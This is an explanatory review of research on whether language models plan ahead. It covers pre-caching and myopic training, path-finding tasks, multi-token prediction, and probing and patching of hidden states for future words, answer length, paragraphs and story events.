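Konopka (2025), in *Scope of Message Planning*, had English speakers describe pictures such as a tailor cutting a dress. Some pictures included a second dress, so that speakers had to say "the long dress" or "the dress with sleeves". Between 200 and 600 milliseconds after the picture appeared, where speakers looked already depended on whether there was a second object to rule out, although they could have put this off because the object comes last in the sentence. They began to speak after about two seconds,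 and about 0.16 seconds later when there was a second object. They also tended to postpone the details when the object would be hard to describe. Konopka concluded that the early message plan can reach to the end of the sentence but is coarse.

Longer descriptions have a similar structure. In *Planning to be incremental*, Tachihara, Barker and colleagues (2025) recorded 30 people describing 30 scenes. People tended to mention objects together if they were close in space or meaning, and took longer to begin on an object from a new cluster. The paper contrasts plans grouped in this way with "flat" ones, using the example of a cook with 20 ingredients, which have more than two quintillion possible orders. A cook who first decides the order of four dishes, and then the order of the five ingredients within each, has only 24 + 4 × 120 = 504 orders to consider.

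Zhang, Lévy and colleagues (2025), in *From Thought to Action*, found a similar sequence in the brain activity of 35 skilled typists. Information about the context rose first, then information about the word, then its syllables, then its letters. The researchers could detect a word about 1.5 seconds before the typist began it, its first syllable about 0.5 seconds before, and its first letter about 0.2 seconds before. But the typists had briefly memorised the sentences, so the recordings are evidence of how people type a sentence they already have in mind, not how they compose one.

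These findings about people fit progressive determination well. A model trained on what people write might have learned to work the same way, or it might reproduce the results of human planning by other means. It can't stop to think at a boundary as a speaker does, because it uses the same number of layers for every token.

### Planning that is short and depends on the task

A third group of researchers finds that models plan only a short way ahead and only on tasks where they have learned to, but do so more reliably as they get larger. Hanna and Ameisen studied Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and found that simple planning grew stronger with size, but even the large models seldom planned far ahead.

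How far ahead a model prepares also seems to depend on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured how much information a model's hidden states before an output share with its later decisions. The shared information fell quickly with distance when the model had to follow a formal grammar, but when it had to find a path, the information stayed high and was sometimes higher for a later step than for the next one.

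*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani and Watts, 2025) found that Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, switched between planning and improvising across similar short programming problems, and even from one token to the next. Training the model to follow instructions refined its existing planning. Studies of rhyme also give mixed results. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) found that open models seem to choose a rhyme only when they write it. According to *Where's the Plan?* (2026), information that could support a plan grows with model size, but models differ in whether and where they use it.

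This view risks fitting almost any result. If a model plans on one task but not another, the result supports the view whichever task it is, unless someone predicted which one beforehand. The claim about size is easier to refute because, if it is true, larger models of the same family should plan more.

Short-range planning is also compatible with part of Benzon's view. A model could settle on writing a fairy tale within the first few words and still choose each word only a phrase ahead, much as Konopka's speakers had a coarse message in mind but planned the wording only a little ahead. The disagreement is over whether decisions about plot and structure guide the words over long stretches of text.

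The table shows what each view predicts. The last two rows are the weakest tests because they concern only the text, and by the chain rule, a model of any of the three types could in principle produce the same texts.

| Evidence | Flat choice | Progressive determination | Short, task-dependent planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Models gain little from preparing for later tokens | Models learn to prepare for long stretches of text | Models learn to prepare where a task requires it, and larger ones do so more |
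| Hidden states | Probes find little about later text beyond what the text so far already suggests | Probes find kind, topic and structure early, and exact words late | Probes find particular later words a short way ahead, on some tasks |
| Interventions | Removing a representation of a later word leaves the words before it unchanged | Changing a representation of topic or structure changes many later details together | Removing a representation of a later word changes the few words before it, in some models |
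| Repeated sampling | Continuations come to agree in no particular order of size | Continuations agree on kind and plot first, and on wording last | Continuations agree on a particular word shortly before it, mostly on tightly constrained tasks |
| Long-range structure | Distant parts of a text are only loosely related | Texts have sections within sections, and distant parts fit together | Texts are well organised over short stretches and less so over long ones |

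## Whether training rewards preparing for later words

Pretraining scores a language model on predicting one token at a time, but it can also reward the model for preparing for later tokens. In "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant", the model predicts "accountant" at the position of "an", where attention reads hidden states from "records" and "is". If the prediction is poor, training sends the error back through attention and adjusts the parameters to make those earlier hidden states more useful. The model may therefore learn to compute something at "is" that helps only with predicting "accountant".

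### The error from later tokens

Training relies on the gradient, which gives the slope of the total error with respect to each parameter. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, split the gradient into parts by imagining that each position has its own copy of the parameters. If θ_i is the copy at position i and ℓ_j is the error at position j, the gradient is:

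∇ℓ = Σ_i Σ_{j ≥ i} ∇_{θ_i} ℓ_j

The diagonal terms, where j = i, reward the computation at a position for predicting the next token. The off-diagonal terms, where j is greater than i, reward it for helping to predict later tokens. A sequence of 64 positions has 64 diagonal terms and 2,016 off-diagonal ones. The diagonal terms can still dominate, as they did throughout the training of Pythia-410M, an open model with published checkpoints from the whole run.

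Wu and colleagues proposed two explanations for why hidden states hold information that later positions use. In *pre-caching*, the model computes something now that helps only with later tokens. *Breadcrumbs* are information the model computes for the current token that also happens to help later. At "is", working out that the noun probably begins with a vowel helps the model predict "an" as the next word, so it would leave a breadcrumb. Working out whether the noun is "accountant" or "auditor" doesn't affect the article, so doing it at "is" would be pre-caching.

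To tell the two apart, they used *myopic* training, which leaves out the off-diagonal terms. Later positions in a myopic model can still read earlier hidden states, but training treats those states as fixed, so it never rewards the model for making them useful later. The *myopia gap* is the difference in loss (average prediction error) between a myopic model and an ordinary one, and a small gap means that breadcrumbs are enough.

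### Tasks that need preparation

Wu and colleagues began with an artificial task on which pre-caching should help. At each position n, a two-layer model receives a random number x_n and a switch z_n, which is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. It has to output:

y_n = z_n × [sin(10x_{n−1}) + … + sin(10x_{n−10})] + (1 − z_n) × x_n

The model only has to copy x_n when the switch is off, but it needs the sines of the ten previous numbers when the switch is on. If it computes each sine as the number arrives, it can later add up the ten stored values. Otherwise, it has to compute all ten sines in a single layer.

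| Probability that the switch is on | Loss, myopic training | Loss, ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.10 | 0.096 |
| 0.1 | 0.97 | 0.016 |
| 0.3 | 1.03 | 0.0030 |
| 1 | 1.26 | 0.0074 |

For comparison, a model that always outputs zero has a loss of 1.26, so the myopic models learned very little. When p is 0.01, there is a 90% chance that none of the next ten outputs will need a given sine, yet the ordinary model learned to compute it. Probes could read sin(10x_n) from the hidden state after the first layer at position n, where the model has no immediate use for it. Because the probes were linear, they could not have computed the sine from x_n themselves.

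Multiplication gave a similar result. Wu and colleagues trained models with GPT-2-small's architecture to multiply numbers of up to eight digits. When the first number had four digits and the second had eight, the ordinary model was right 99% of the time and the myopic model 26%. They also padded five-digit numbers with zeros to ten digits. The ordinary model improved, which suggests that it used the extra positions for calculations that weren't needed to predict the next zero. The myopic model's accuracy on pairs of five-digit numbers fell from 39% to 5%.

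### A small gap on ordinary text

Transformers can learn to pre-cache when a task depends on it. Wu and colleagues tested whether they also learn to do so from ordinary text by training models the size of GPT-2 small from scratch on 4.6 million passages of 64 tokens each.

| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Each position reads only its own token | 5.33 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic, but reading earlier hidden states from the ordinary model | 3.26 |

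The myopia gap was 0.12, so the myopic model typically gave the true next token about 11% less probability than the ordinary model did. Reading earlier positions lowered the ordinary model's loss by 2.05, and the myopic model achieved 94% of that improvement from breadcrumbs alone. The model in the last row could use all its computation to predict the next token, because a separate, ordinary model supplied the earlier hidden states. Its loss was only 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's, so preparing for later tokens seems to reduce an ordinary model's immediate accuracy very little.

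Wu and colleagues trained Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters in both ways, and the gap grew with size from 70 million parameters upwards. They concluded that small models mostly leave breadcrumbs and that pre-caching becomes more important with scale. However, they had too little data to train the larger models from scratch, so they started from checkpoints that had already had ordinary training. Part of the trend could therefore reflect how hard it is for a larger model to adapt to myopic training in a short run. The passages were only 64 tokens long, so the experiments did not test whether models prepare for the next paragraph, and even the largest model is small by 2026 standards.

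A follow-up, *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026), divides the gradient into direct, pre-cached and shared parts. The shared part exists because every position uses the same parameters. Training that rewards a computation at one position may therefore cause the model to run it at others, where it has no use. If so, a feature that doesn't help predict the next token is not necessarily preparation for a later one.

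Hanna and Ameisen point out that pre-caching also differs from planning in their sense. The stored sines are not a plan to write any particular word. Conversely, a representation of "accountant" at "is" can help the model predict "an", the very next token. The diagonal terms reward that directly, so even a myopic model could in principle learn to plan backward from the noun. The small gap in GPT-2-sized models is evidence that they do little preparation that has no immediate use, but it doesn't show whether a model chooses "an" to fit "accountant".

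### A task on which the model learns a shortcut

Rewarding foresight is not enough if training can't find the computation that produces it. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that teacher forcing can prevent a model from finding it, and designed a simple path-finding task to show this. Several arms lead away from a central node, and the model has to find the arm that ends at a given goal. For example, a graph might have these two arms:

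12 → 40 → 8 → 71 → 5

12 → 33 → 90 → 27 → 64

The model receives the links in random order, followed by the start, 12, and the goal, 64. It has to write the path 12, 33, 90, 27, 64. The only difficult step is choosing 33 instead of 40. A model could choose correctly by working backward before it writes anything, since only 27 leads to 64, only 90 leads to 27, and only 33 leads to 90.

Teacher forcing gives the model an easier way to predict most of the answer. When it has to predict 90, its input already includes 33, so it can look for the link that begins with 33. The same lookup then gives 27 and 64. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the *Clever Hans cheat*, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from people nearby. Once the model has learned the lookup, only the error on 33 can still train it to trace the path backward.

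That error gives little guidance. Suppose the model has ten possible operations for each of the three backward steps. Only one of the 1,000 combinations finds 33, and a combination with two correct steps does no better than one with none, so training can't build up the correct combination gradually.

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained models on 200,000 graphs and tested them on new graphs of the same shape. The table gives the percentage of paths that GPT-2 Large, a pretrained model with 36 layers, got completely right. The path lengths include the central node.

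| Graph | Ordinary training | Earlier answer tokens hidden | Path written in reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 arms, length 5 | 48.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 2 arms, length 20 | 49.2 | 0.0 | 99.9 |
| 5 arms, length 5 | 19.4 | 99.0 | 99.6 |
| 10 arms, length 5 | 10.3 | 97.8 | 99.8 |
| 20 arms, length 5 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 99.9 |

After ordinary training, the model did about as well as it would by picking an arm at random. When given a random first node, it followed that node's arm to the end almost every time on graphs with up to ten arms, whether or not the arm led to the goal. Mamba, which has a different design, failed in much the same way, so the problem is not specific to transformers.

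The other two columns show that GPT-2 Large can solve the task. Writing the path in reverse turns every step into a lookup. In the version with hidden answer tokens, the researchers replaced the earlier nodes of the answer with dummy tokens, so the model had to predict the whole path from the graph. On five-armed graphs, it learned the nodes nearest the goal first, as one would expect if it were working backward. Smaller models trained from scratch mostly failed this version, and even GPT-2 Large couldn't learn it on the largest graphs.

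Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that stories present the same difficulty. In their example, a character betrays a friend but later proves to be a double agent who failed on purpose. An author has to know this when writing the betrayal. A model in training is given the betrayal and the backstory before it has to predict the explanation. It could learn to explain earlier events without learning to prepare for later ones, and would then write arbitrary twists followed by contrived resolutions. Benzon's story about Aurora would fit this pattern if ChatGPT gave her a beautiful voice by habit and only later worked it into the plot. Bachmann and Nagarajan did not test the conjecture on stories, and they say it is unclear whether the failure extends to ordinary text.

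### Small changes that make the task learnable

Frydenlund's *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) established that standard language models can represent a solution to the task, but left open whether training could find it. Frydenlund's *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) showed that training can, at least on small graphs, with only minor changes to the training examples.

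One change was to name a random node on the correct arm as the goal instead of always naming the last one. If the goal is 90, the model has to trace back only one step to find 33. Easy examples like this teach the operation that harder ones repeat. Mixing arms of different lengths also worked, as did hiding or replacing some of the earlier answer tokens. Most of the successful methods kept teacher forcing, and several left the lookup available. Frydenlund therefore argues that the main obstacle is the lack of easier versions of the problem that would help the model learn the backward search, rather than the shortcut itself.

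Another experiment suggests that choosing between arms causes little of the difficulty. Frydenlund asked models to match the first node of each arm with its last node before giving the answer. The models could often identify the first nodes but could not follow the links to the right ends, although following them involves no choice. Only 4 of 80 runs solved the task.

Frydenlund considers the conjecture about stories unfounded, or at least very limited. The experiments support a narrower conclusion than that, because every method stopped working as the arms became longer or more numerous, and Frydenlund trained no models on stories either. But ordinary text contains easy examples of the kind the original task lacks. To choose "an" before "accountant", a model has to anticipate only one word, while in other sentences the relevant word is further away. If models need such examples to learn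 foresight, short-range planning should be much easier to learn than planning a twist several pages ahead.

### Training on several tokens at once

Developers can also change what the model has to predict. *Looking beyond the next token* keeps the usual objective and rearranges the training text, but most of the replies to Bachmann and Nagarajan add further predictions. In *multi-token prediction*, the model predicts several later tokens from the same position:

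L = −Σ_t Σ_{k=1…n} log P(x_{t+k} | x_1, …, x_t)

With n = 2, the model has to predict both "an" and "accountant" at "is", before it sees the article. This training directly rewards the model for representing the noun early. In *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*, Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2024) gave each later token its own output layers on top of a shared network. The model can still write one token at a time, using only the layers for the next token.

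In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) applied multi-token training to graphs with two arms of five nodes. Predicting one extra token raised accuracy from 50% to 100%. To test whether this training helped only by blocking the lookup, they built a task with a choice at every step, where the lookup is useless. Models with ordinary training gradually learned this task, but those with multi-token training still did better in most settings, especially when data was limited or the model was small.

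Huang and colleagues also analysed a simplified two-layer model on a path of three nodes. They proved that multi-token training leads the first layer to attend to the goal and the second to find the node that points to it, so the model works backward from the goal before it writes the first step. The extra prediction makes this possible by giving the first layer its own training signal. In ordinary training, the signals for the two layers are entangled.

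The benefit varies widely between tasks. On 3-SAT, where the model must find true or false values that satisfy a set of conditions, predicting seven tokens raised accuracy from 10% to 87%. On Countdown, where it must combine given numbers to reach a target, accuracy rose only from 60% to 65%. *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction* (2025) found similarly modest gains on Blocksworld from predicting one extra token, from 46% to 51% with the smallest training set and from 78% to 79% with the largest.

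Multi-token prediction doesn't always solve the path-finding task either. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), models trained to predict four tokens failed on graphs with five arms of length five, while a model trained to predict the order of upcoming tokens solved them perfectly. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), a model trained to predict its own next hidden state scored close to 100% on every graph tested.

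Gloeckle and colleagues found that the benefit of training a model to predict several tokens at once depended on the model's size. Their model with 13 billion parameters solved 12% more problems on one programming benchmark and 17% more on another than a comparable next-token model, but their smallest models did worse than comparable next-token models. On natural language tasks, training a model with 7 billion parameters to predict four tokens at once improved its summaries but lowered its scores on multiple-choice tests.

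Czinczoll, de Melo and colleagues (2026), in *LightMTP*, measured how much this preparation worsens next-token prediction in models of about 1.5 billion parameters. They divided the increase in next-token error by the improvement in how well probes could read later tokens from the hidden states. All the methods they compared improved accuracy on Countdown except one, which was unstable. The best multi-token method reached 59%, compared with 46% for ordinary training. But the multi-token methods also made the models worse at predicting the next token. On a test of guessing the last word of a passage, the method modelled on DeepSeek-V3's training lowered accuracy from 44% to 36%.

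The size of the trade-off depends on the method. Czinczoll and colleagues reduced it by having models predict their own later hidden states instead of exact tokens, which raised Countdown accuracy to as much as 57% and left general language performance almost unchanged. Some major models are no longer trained only to predict the next token, even in pretraining. DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, was trained to predict one extra token beyond the next.

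These gains show that ordinary training can fail to teach a model some foresight it could learn. Ordinary models may still have some foresight, and a model that solves Countdown more often has not necessarily learned to plan its sentences.

### Rewarding whole answers

Reinforcement learning may also push a model to plan. The model writes a complete answer, the training procedure scores it, and the tokens in high-scoring answers become more probable. In the path-finding example, a model that starts with 40 would follow the links to 5, miss the goal and receive no reward. Under teacher forcing, it would never have to continue from 40 during training.

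McGoldrick drew the same contrast with the two chess programs, one imitating grandmasters and the other playing to win. An early token that makes a good ending harder to reach should become less probable, even if it reads naturally at that point. This probably favors choosing early words to suit the ending.

Reinforcement learning may not teach a model to plan from scratch. A low reward for starting with 40 shows only that 40 was wrong, and teacher forcing already provides this information by giving 33 as the right answer. Bachmann and Nagarajan trained GPT-2 Large on the first node alone, with no later nodes to look up, and it still scored only 50% on graphs with two arms. They also doubt that a model could discover a good plan through feedback if it almost never writes one. If an answer depends on 20 choices between two options, random guessing gets them all right about once in a million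 attempts. A model that already plans a little would succeed more often, so reinforcement learning might strengthen planning more easily than create it.

The reward also doesn't determine how the model reaches a good ending. The model could learn good openings, like the chess program with a stored move for every position. It could also write out its reasoning before the answer. The plan would then be in the text, and the hidden states would not need to hold it for long.

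McGoldrick gives an argument but no measurements. Instruction-tuned models score higher on some tests of planning, and later training tends to make outputs less varied. But such training often combines several methods, so neither finding isolates the effect of rewarding whole answers. A more direct test would suppress the same model's representation of "accountant" at "is" before and after reinforcement learning, and compare how far the probability of "an" falls.

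## What hidden states reveal about later words, paragraphs and whole answers

Training experiments can show whether a model benefits from preparing for later tokens, but not what it has computed by a particular point in a text. Researchers try to find that out by reading the model's hidden states. They first looked for information about the next few words, and later for the content of the next paragraph and for properties of a whole answer before the model began writing it.

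### The next few words

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested how much of the coming text they could recover from a single hidden state of GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers. For example, the model continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City". The hidden state at "in" has to lead to "New", and the researchers wanted to know whether they could also recover "York" and "City" from it.

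They tried three methods. The simplest was a linear map from the hidden state to the later token (or to the final hidden state from which the model would predict that token), trained separately for each layer and each distance. In the second, they ran the model on unrelated text, such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about", replaced the hidden state at the last token with the one transplanted from "in", and checked whether the model now wrote "New York City". In the third, they replaced the unrelated text with ten vectors, known as a *learned prompt*, which they trained to bring out as much as possible of what the transplanted state held.

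The learned prompt worked best, matching GPT-J's own prediction for the token after next more than 48% of the time when the hidden state came from a middle layer. A table of word-pair frequencies matched it 20.1% of the time, and the linear maps were in between. Accuracy fell slowly with distance. For names that span several tokens, it was 44% for the second token ahead, 42% for the third and 37% for the fourth. Accuracy varied much more with GPT-J's confidence in its next token. When GPT-J gave that token a probability below 30%, the learned prompt recovered the following token 26% of the time, compared with 95% when the probability was above 90%.

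The method can also show the four tokens each hidden state seems to lead to. For "Marty McFly from", the hidden states at "from" led to places such as Australia and Boston in the early layers, and to "Back to the Future" at layer 25.

Two features of the set-up inflate these numbers. Pal and colleagues tested only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which are probably easier than average. In the transplants, the model also received the tokens in between. To predict "York", it had the word "New" as well as the transplanted state, so the state only had to supply the information that "New" didn't. The linear maps didn't receive those tokens, which may partly explain why they did worse.

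*Where's the Plan?* also tested whether linear probes could predict the token several places ahead in ordinary text. Three open models continued passages, always choosing the most likely token, and the researchers trained the probes on 1,000 of the passages. A prediction counted as correct if the true token was among the probe's top five guesses. Accuracy fell steadily with distance, and at eight tokens the probes did no better in any layer than guessing from token frequency alone. The same kind of probe did far better at a similar distance on rhyming couplets, where the last word has to fit a sound, so distance alone does not explain the failure.

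The noun in "is an accountant" is two tokens away from "is", well within the range where probes work. The probes' failure beyond that range on ordinary text is harder to interpret. A model's hidden states may encode that a paragraph is about tax without determining the eighth word ahead, and a probe trained on 1,000 passages has few examples of most words. *Internal Planning in Language Models* reports a test that trained more flexible probes to predict later hidden states instead of exact words, but the results were inconclusive about long-range planning.

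### Properties of a whole answer

A model could have settled how long its answer will be, or which character will appear in it, without having chosen the later words. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict six such properties from the hidden states at the end of the prompt.

| Property | What the model had to do | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|
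| Length in tokens | Follow a general instruction | |
| Number of steps | Solve a maths problem in numbered steps | |
| Choice of animal | Continue a story with a sentence that introduces a new animal | 25% |
| Final choice | Explain briefly, then pick one of five options | 20% |
| Whether the answer is right | Analyse a medical or science question, then pick an option | 50% |
| Whether the model judges a claim correctly | Discuss a statement, then say whether it agrees | 50% |

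The experiments used four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and the base models they were built from. The models always output the most likely token, so a given prompt always produced the same answer. The probes were small networks with one hidden layer.

Dong and colleagues measured how well the probes ranked answers by length and number of steps, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no relation. On Qwen2-7B-Instruct, the probes scored 0.85 for length and 0.82 for steps. On its base version, they scored 0.57 and 0.84, so later training seems to make the length of an answer more predictable from the prompt. Scores fell when the probes were tested on a different dataset from their training data, to 0.64 and 0.66 for the Instruct model and to only 0.30 for length in the base model. On the other four properties, the probes did better than random guessing in every model.

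Dong and colleagues compared models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters in four families. Within a family, probes predicted answer length and the choice of animal more accurately from the hidden states of larger models, but size was a poor predictor of probe accuracy across families. The trend within families fits the claim that planning grows with size, although larger models also have longer hidden states, which give a probe more values to use.

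The probes' accuracy in predicting the choice of animal and the correctness of an answer was high when the model started writing, dropped in the middle and rose again towards the end. Dong and colleagues suggest that the model first outlines the answer, then focuses on local wording, and returns to the outline as the context builds up.

Their training data suggest a less interesting explanation. Dong and colleagues report in an appendix that they added examples cut off a few tokens before the animal, the final choice or the end of the answer. A probe trained on the beginnings of answers and on points near their ends would probably do worst in the middle, whatever the model was doing there. The extra examples may also have raised the scores for length, because when an answer is cut off just before its end, the probe only has to recognise that it is nearly over to predict that few tokens remain.

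In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test of whether hidden states can predict an answer's length. They trained a linear probe only on states from the end of the prompt and compared it with always guessing the median length, the single guess with the lowest average error. Across three models and five datasets of ordinary questions and problems, the probe's average error was 57% to 88% of the error from guessing the median.

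For Llama-3.1-8B on school maths problems, the probe's estimate of answer length was off by 42 tokens on average, compared with 59 for guessing the median length. No probe could have reached zero error, because these models sampled their tokens at random and so gave answers of different lengths to the same prompt. When Merzouk and colleagues had Llama answer each problem ten times, an answer typically differed by 35 tokens from the median of the other nine. If 35 tokens is taken as the lowest possible error, the probe achieved 69% of the possible improvement over guessing the median.

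They also trained a probe to estimate the remaining length at every token of the answer. If the model had fixed the length at the start, this probe should have done no better than a countdown from the first estimate. It beat the countdown by more than a token in 13 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, so the hidden states reflect changes in the likely length as the answer develops.

One such change came at the word "Wait", which often marks where a model begins to correct itself. In answers from Qwen3-4B, the estimate rose by 73 tokens on average at "Wait" and fell by 0.7 at other tokens in similar positions. Merzouk and colleagues point out that the probe may only have learned to associate the word itself with longer answers. If the hidden states do hold an estimate of length, it is more like the plan that Benzon thought ChatGPT rebuilds at every token than a decision made once at the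 start.

Models can't report much of this information when asked, so asking them is a poor substitute for probing their hidden states. Dong and colleagues had models estimate the length of their own answers in words. The base models' estimates had almost no relation to the true lengths, and the chat models' estimates were only slightly better.

### The next paragraph

In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) studied a broader target than length or a choice among four animals. They tried to recover the content of a whole paragraph from the hidden states at the paragraph break before it. They had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct generate up to a million texts and used two methods.

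The first method was a transplant, much like the one in *Future Lens*. They ran the same model on a text containing only a paragraph break, replaced the hidden states at the break in every layer with those from the original text, and let the model write. It could no longer attend to the prompt or the earlier paragraphs, so anything it wrote on the original subject had to come from the transplanted states. The second method used a linear map, trained to turn the hidden states into a vector in SONAR, a separate system that compresses a passage into 1,024 numbers and can turn them back into text.

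For comparison, the model also received only the first few tokens of the real paragraph. An embedding model measured how similar each recovered paragraph was to the original, and another language model scored how closely their subjects and details matched.

| What the new paragraph came from | Similarity (1 = identical) | Related subject or closer | Shared details with some supporting facts |
|---|---|---|---|
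| Blank text | 0.20 | 4% | |
| First five tokens of the original | 0.50 | | 17% |
| First ten tokens of the original | | 51% | |
| Transplanted states | 0.43 | 43% | 15% |
| Linear map to SONAR | 0.55 | 76% | 3% |
| All the earlier text | 0.82 | 99% | 79% |

The hidden states at the break were therefore about as informative as the first five tokens of the paragraph. The linear map recovered the subject well but the details poorly. Pochinkov and colleagues acknowledge that a trained decoder may infer a plan that is not there. For example, a map trained on enough texts could learn that paragraphs about treatment usually follow paragraphs about symptoms. The transplant involves no training, so it can't pick up such patterns. Its scores are lower, but they are better evidence that the information is in a form the model itself can use.

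They then applied a similar map to the states just after the prompt, to try to produce an outline of the entire text. Compared with a summary of what the model went on to write, 54% of the outlines were at least moderately close in subject, but only 24% shared even basic details. The prompts had given a title and a rough list of topics, so the map may have taken even the subject from them.

Another experiment tested when information about a new paragraph appears in the model's hidden states. Pochinkov and colleagues had Gemma-2-9B write pairs of paragraphs on different topics, such as blockchain followed by Mayan architecture, and transplanted hidden states from tokens before, at and after the paragraph break. They then measured how similar the model's new text was to the second paragraph. Over 20 pairs, the average similarity was 0.12 for states from before the break, 0.48 at the break and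 0.65 after it. They concluded that Gemma forms its plan for a paragraph largely when it reaches the break.

The jump at the break fits Benzon's description of a range of plausible tokens that changes at segment boundaries. The low figure before the break is weaker evidence, because a transplanted state makes the model continue from that point, so a state from the middle of a paragraph produces more of the same paragraph. The state could also contain a plan for the next paragraph that never appears in the output.

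### When a readable future is not a plan

Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model counting by twos (0, 2, 4, 6 and so on). A probe on the model's hidden state at "4" could predict the 8 equally well whether the model was following a fixed rule or had already represented the 8 and wrote the 6 in order to reach it.

Dong and colleagues' definition of planning excludes this example. It requires hidden states to encode a later property that cannot be inferred from the next token, and when a model counts by twos, a 6 after the 4 is enough to infer the 8. They also wrote their prompts to block such shortcuts. If a model has to answer yes or no in either French or English, a probe can tell "oui" from "yes" by detecting the language. Asking for an explanation before the final choice keeps the first token from revealing that choice.

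But a property that can't be predicted from the next token may still be obvious from the prompt. In one of Merzouk and colleagues' tasks, the prompt asks the model to count up to some number no greater than 300. The count begins the same way whatever the limit is, so the length of the answer can't be predicted from the first token. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B predicted the length with an average error of 30 tokens, compared with 150 for always guessing the median. Under Dong and colleagues' definition, the model has planned the length of its answer, even though it only had to read a number in the prompt.

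Merzouk and colleagues found that probes trained on such counting tasks estimated the remaining length of answers to ordinary questions less accurately than guessing the median, in all 22 combinations they tried. Probes trained on ordinary questions beat the median on counting tasks in 10 of 18 combinations. The counting probes had probably learned to read the number in the prompt rather than a general signal of how much the model had left to write.

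Ordinary prompts also contain some information about the answer. A request for the causes of a war will usually get a longer reply than a request for the capital of Texas. Merzouk and colleagues predicted the length of Llama's answers to maths problems from the problems' length and vocabulary, without using the model. These predictions achieved about half of the probe's improvement over predicting the median length. The other half might come from the model's estimate of how it will answer, or from features of the problem that word counts don't capture, such as how many calculations it needs.

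The same doubt applies to the animals in Dong and colleagues' stories. If a story begins beside a pond, the model is likely to introduce a duck or a frog, so a probe that detects the pond will often predict the animal correctly. Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the hidden states at the end of the prompt contained a decision or only such clues.

They first repeated the original experiment, using 1,000 children's stories and keeping those in which the model introduced one of its four most common animals. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, their probe's F1 score, a measure of accuracy for which 1 is perfect, was between 0.6 and 0.7 in every layer except the first, close to the original result. On Qwen-3 models, the scores were about 0.6 for two models and below 0.5 for the rest.

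Hanna and Ameisen then used activation patching. Suppose one prompt leads the model to write about a fox and another leads it to write about an owl. They replaced the hidden states in every layer at the last token of the fox prompt with those from the owl prompt, then let the model continue. If those states determined the animal, the model should have written about an owl. In every model they tested, the animal from the other prompt appeared less than 10% of the time. The model still wrote about its original animal more than 70% of the time.

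The first sentence of the fox story was still in the attention cache at earlier positions, so the model could have used it to work out the animal when it had to name one. The information could be read from the last token, but the model did not depend on it there. This result doesn't rule out a decision spread over several positions, because patching one would leave the others in place. Hanna and Ameisen accept that a plan with several parts would require changing all of them, and they note that Llama-3-8B, the only model also tested in the original study, responded more than the others.

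They had a second reason to doubt that the model was planning. One story continued with "a small, curious fox darted into the garage". Many animals are small and curious, so the words before "fox" do little to prepare for it. Even if the model had chosen the fox in advance, that choice would have been forward planning with no sign of backward planning.

Dong and colleagues had already said that their probes did not show whether these representations influence what the model writes, and they called for interventions to find out. The patching result therefore doesn't contradict their measurements, but it counts against calling them evidence of planning.

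Interventions provide stronger evidence for answer length. Merzouk and colleagues added the direction their probe had found to Llama's hidden states in one layer while the model solved maths problems, which made the solutions longer. Subtracting it made them shorter. Sheng (2025), in *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, found a similar direction in models that reason in writing before they answer, and showed that it changes the score of the token that ends the reasoning. A model could control length this way without any outline of the answer's content, just by making stopping more or less likely at each step.

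### Whether larger features come first

Probes can predict the rough length of an answer from the prompt and the subject of a paragraph from the break before it, but they can predict exact words only a few tokens ahead. This pattern fits progressive determination, but large features may also be easier to predict for reasons unrelated to the order in which a model determines them. There are far fewer subjects than words, and a subject usually continues from the preceding text. A fair comparison needs a baseline that is given the same text but not the model's hidden states.

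Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, provided such a baseline for stories. They gave four open models with 24 to 32 billion parameters the prompt "Write a long story" and collected 500 stories from each. Another language model marked the main events, about 12 per story, and labelled each by whether something changed within a character, between characters or in the world around them. An event could have more than one label. Three people checked the events in 30 of the stories, and 92% of the events were accepted by at least two of them.

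Jung and colleagues used probes at the end of each event in a story to predict the types of later events. For at least four events ahead, about a third of an average story, the probes did better in all four models than a guess based on how common each type was. By itself, this would be good evidence that models settle the course of a story well before the wording.

Jung and colleagues then trained the same kind of probe on embeddings of the story so far, computed by a separate model from the text alone. In every model tested, the hidden states gave better predictions of the next event. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the probes on hidden states scored between 0.64 and 0.75, which was 0.04 to 0.09 above the better of two text-only methods. For events after the next one, the hidden states did not reliably outperform both methods.

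The probes may therefore have predicted several events ahead using only what an attentive reader could guess. If a story has been about two estranged sisters, more changes between characters are likely, whether or not the model has planned a reconciliation. The probes' advantage over text-only methods for the next event is more interesting because it suggests that the model has begun to plan that event in a way those methods could not detect. Events were about 340 characters of text apart on average, which is further ahead than the few tokens in *Future Lens* but far short of a whole plot.

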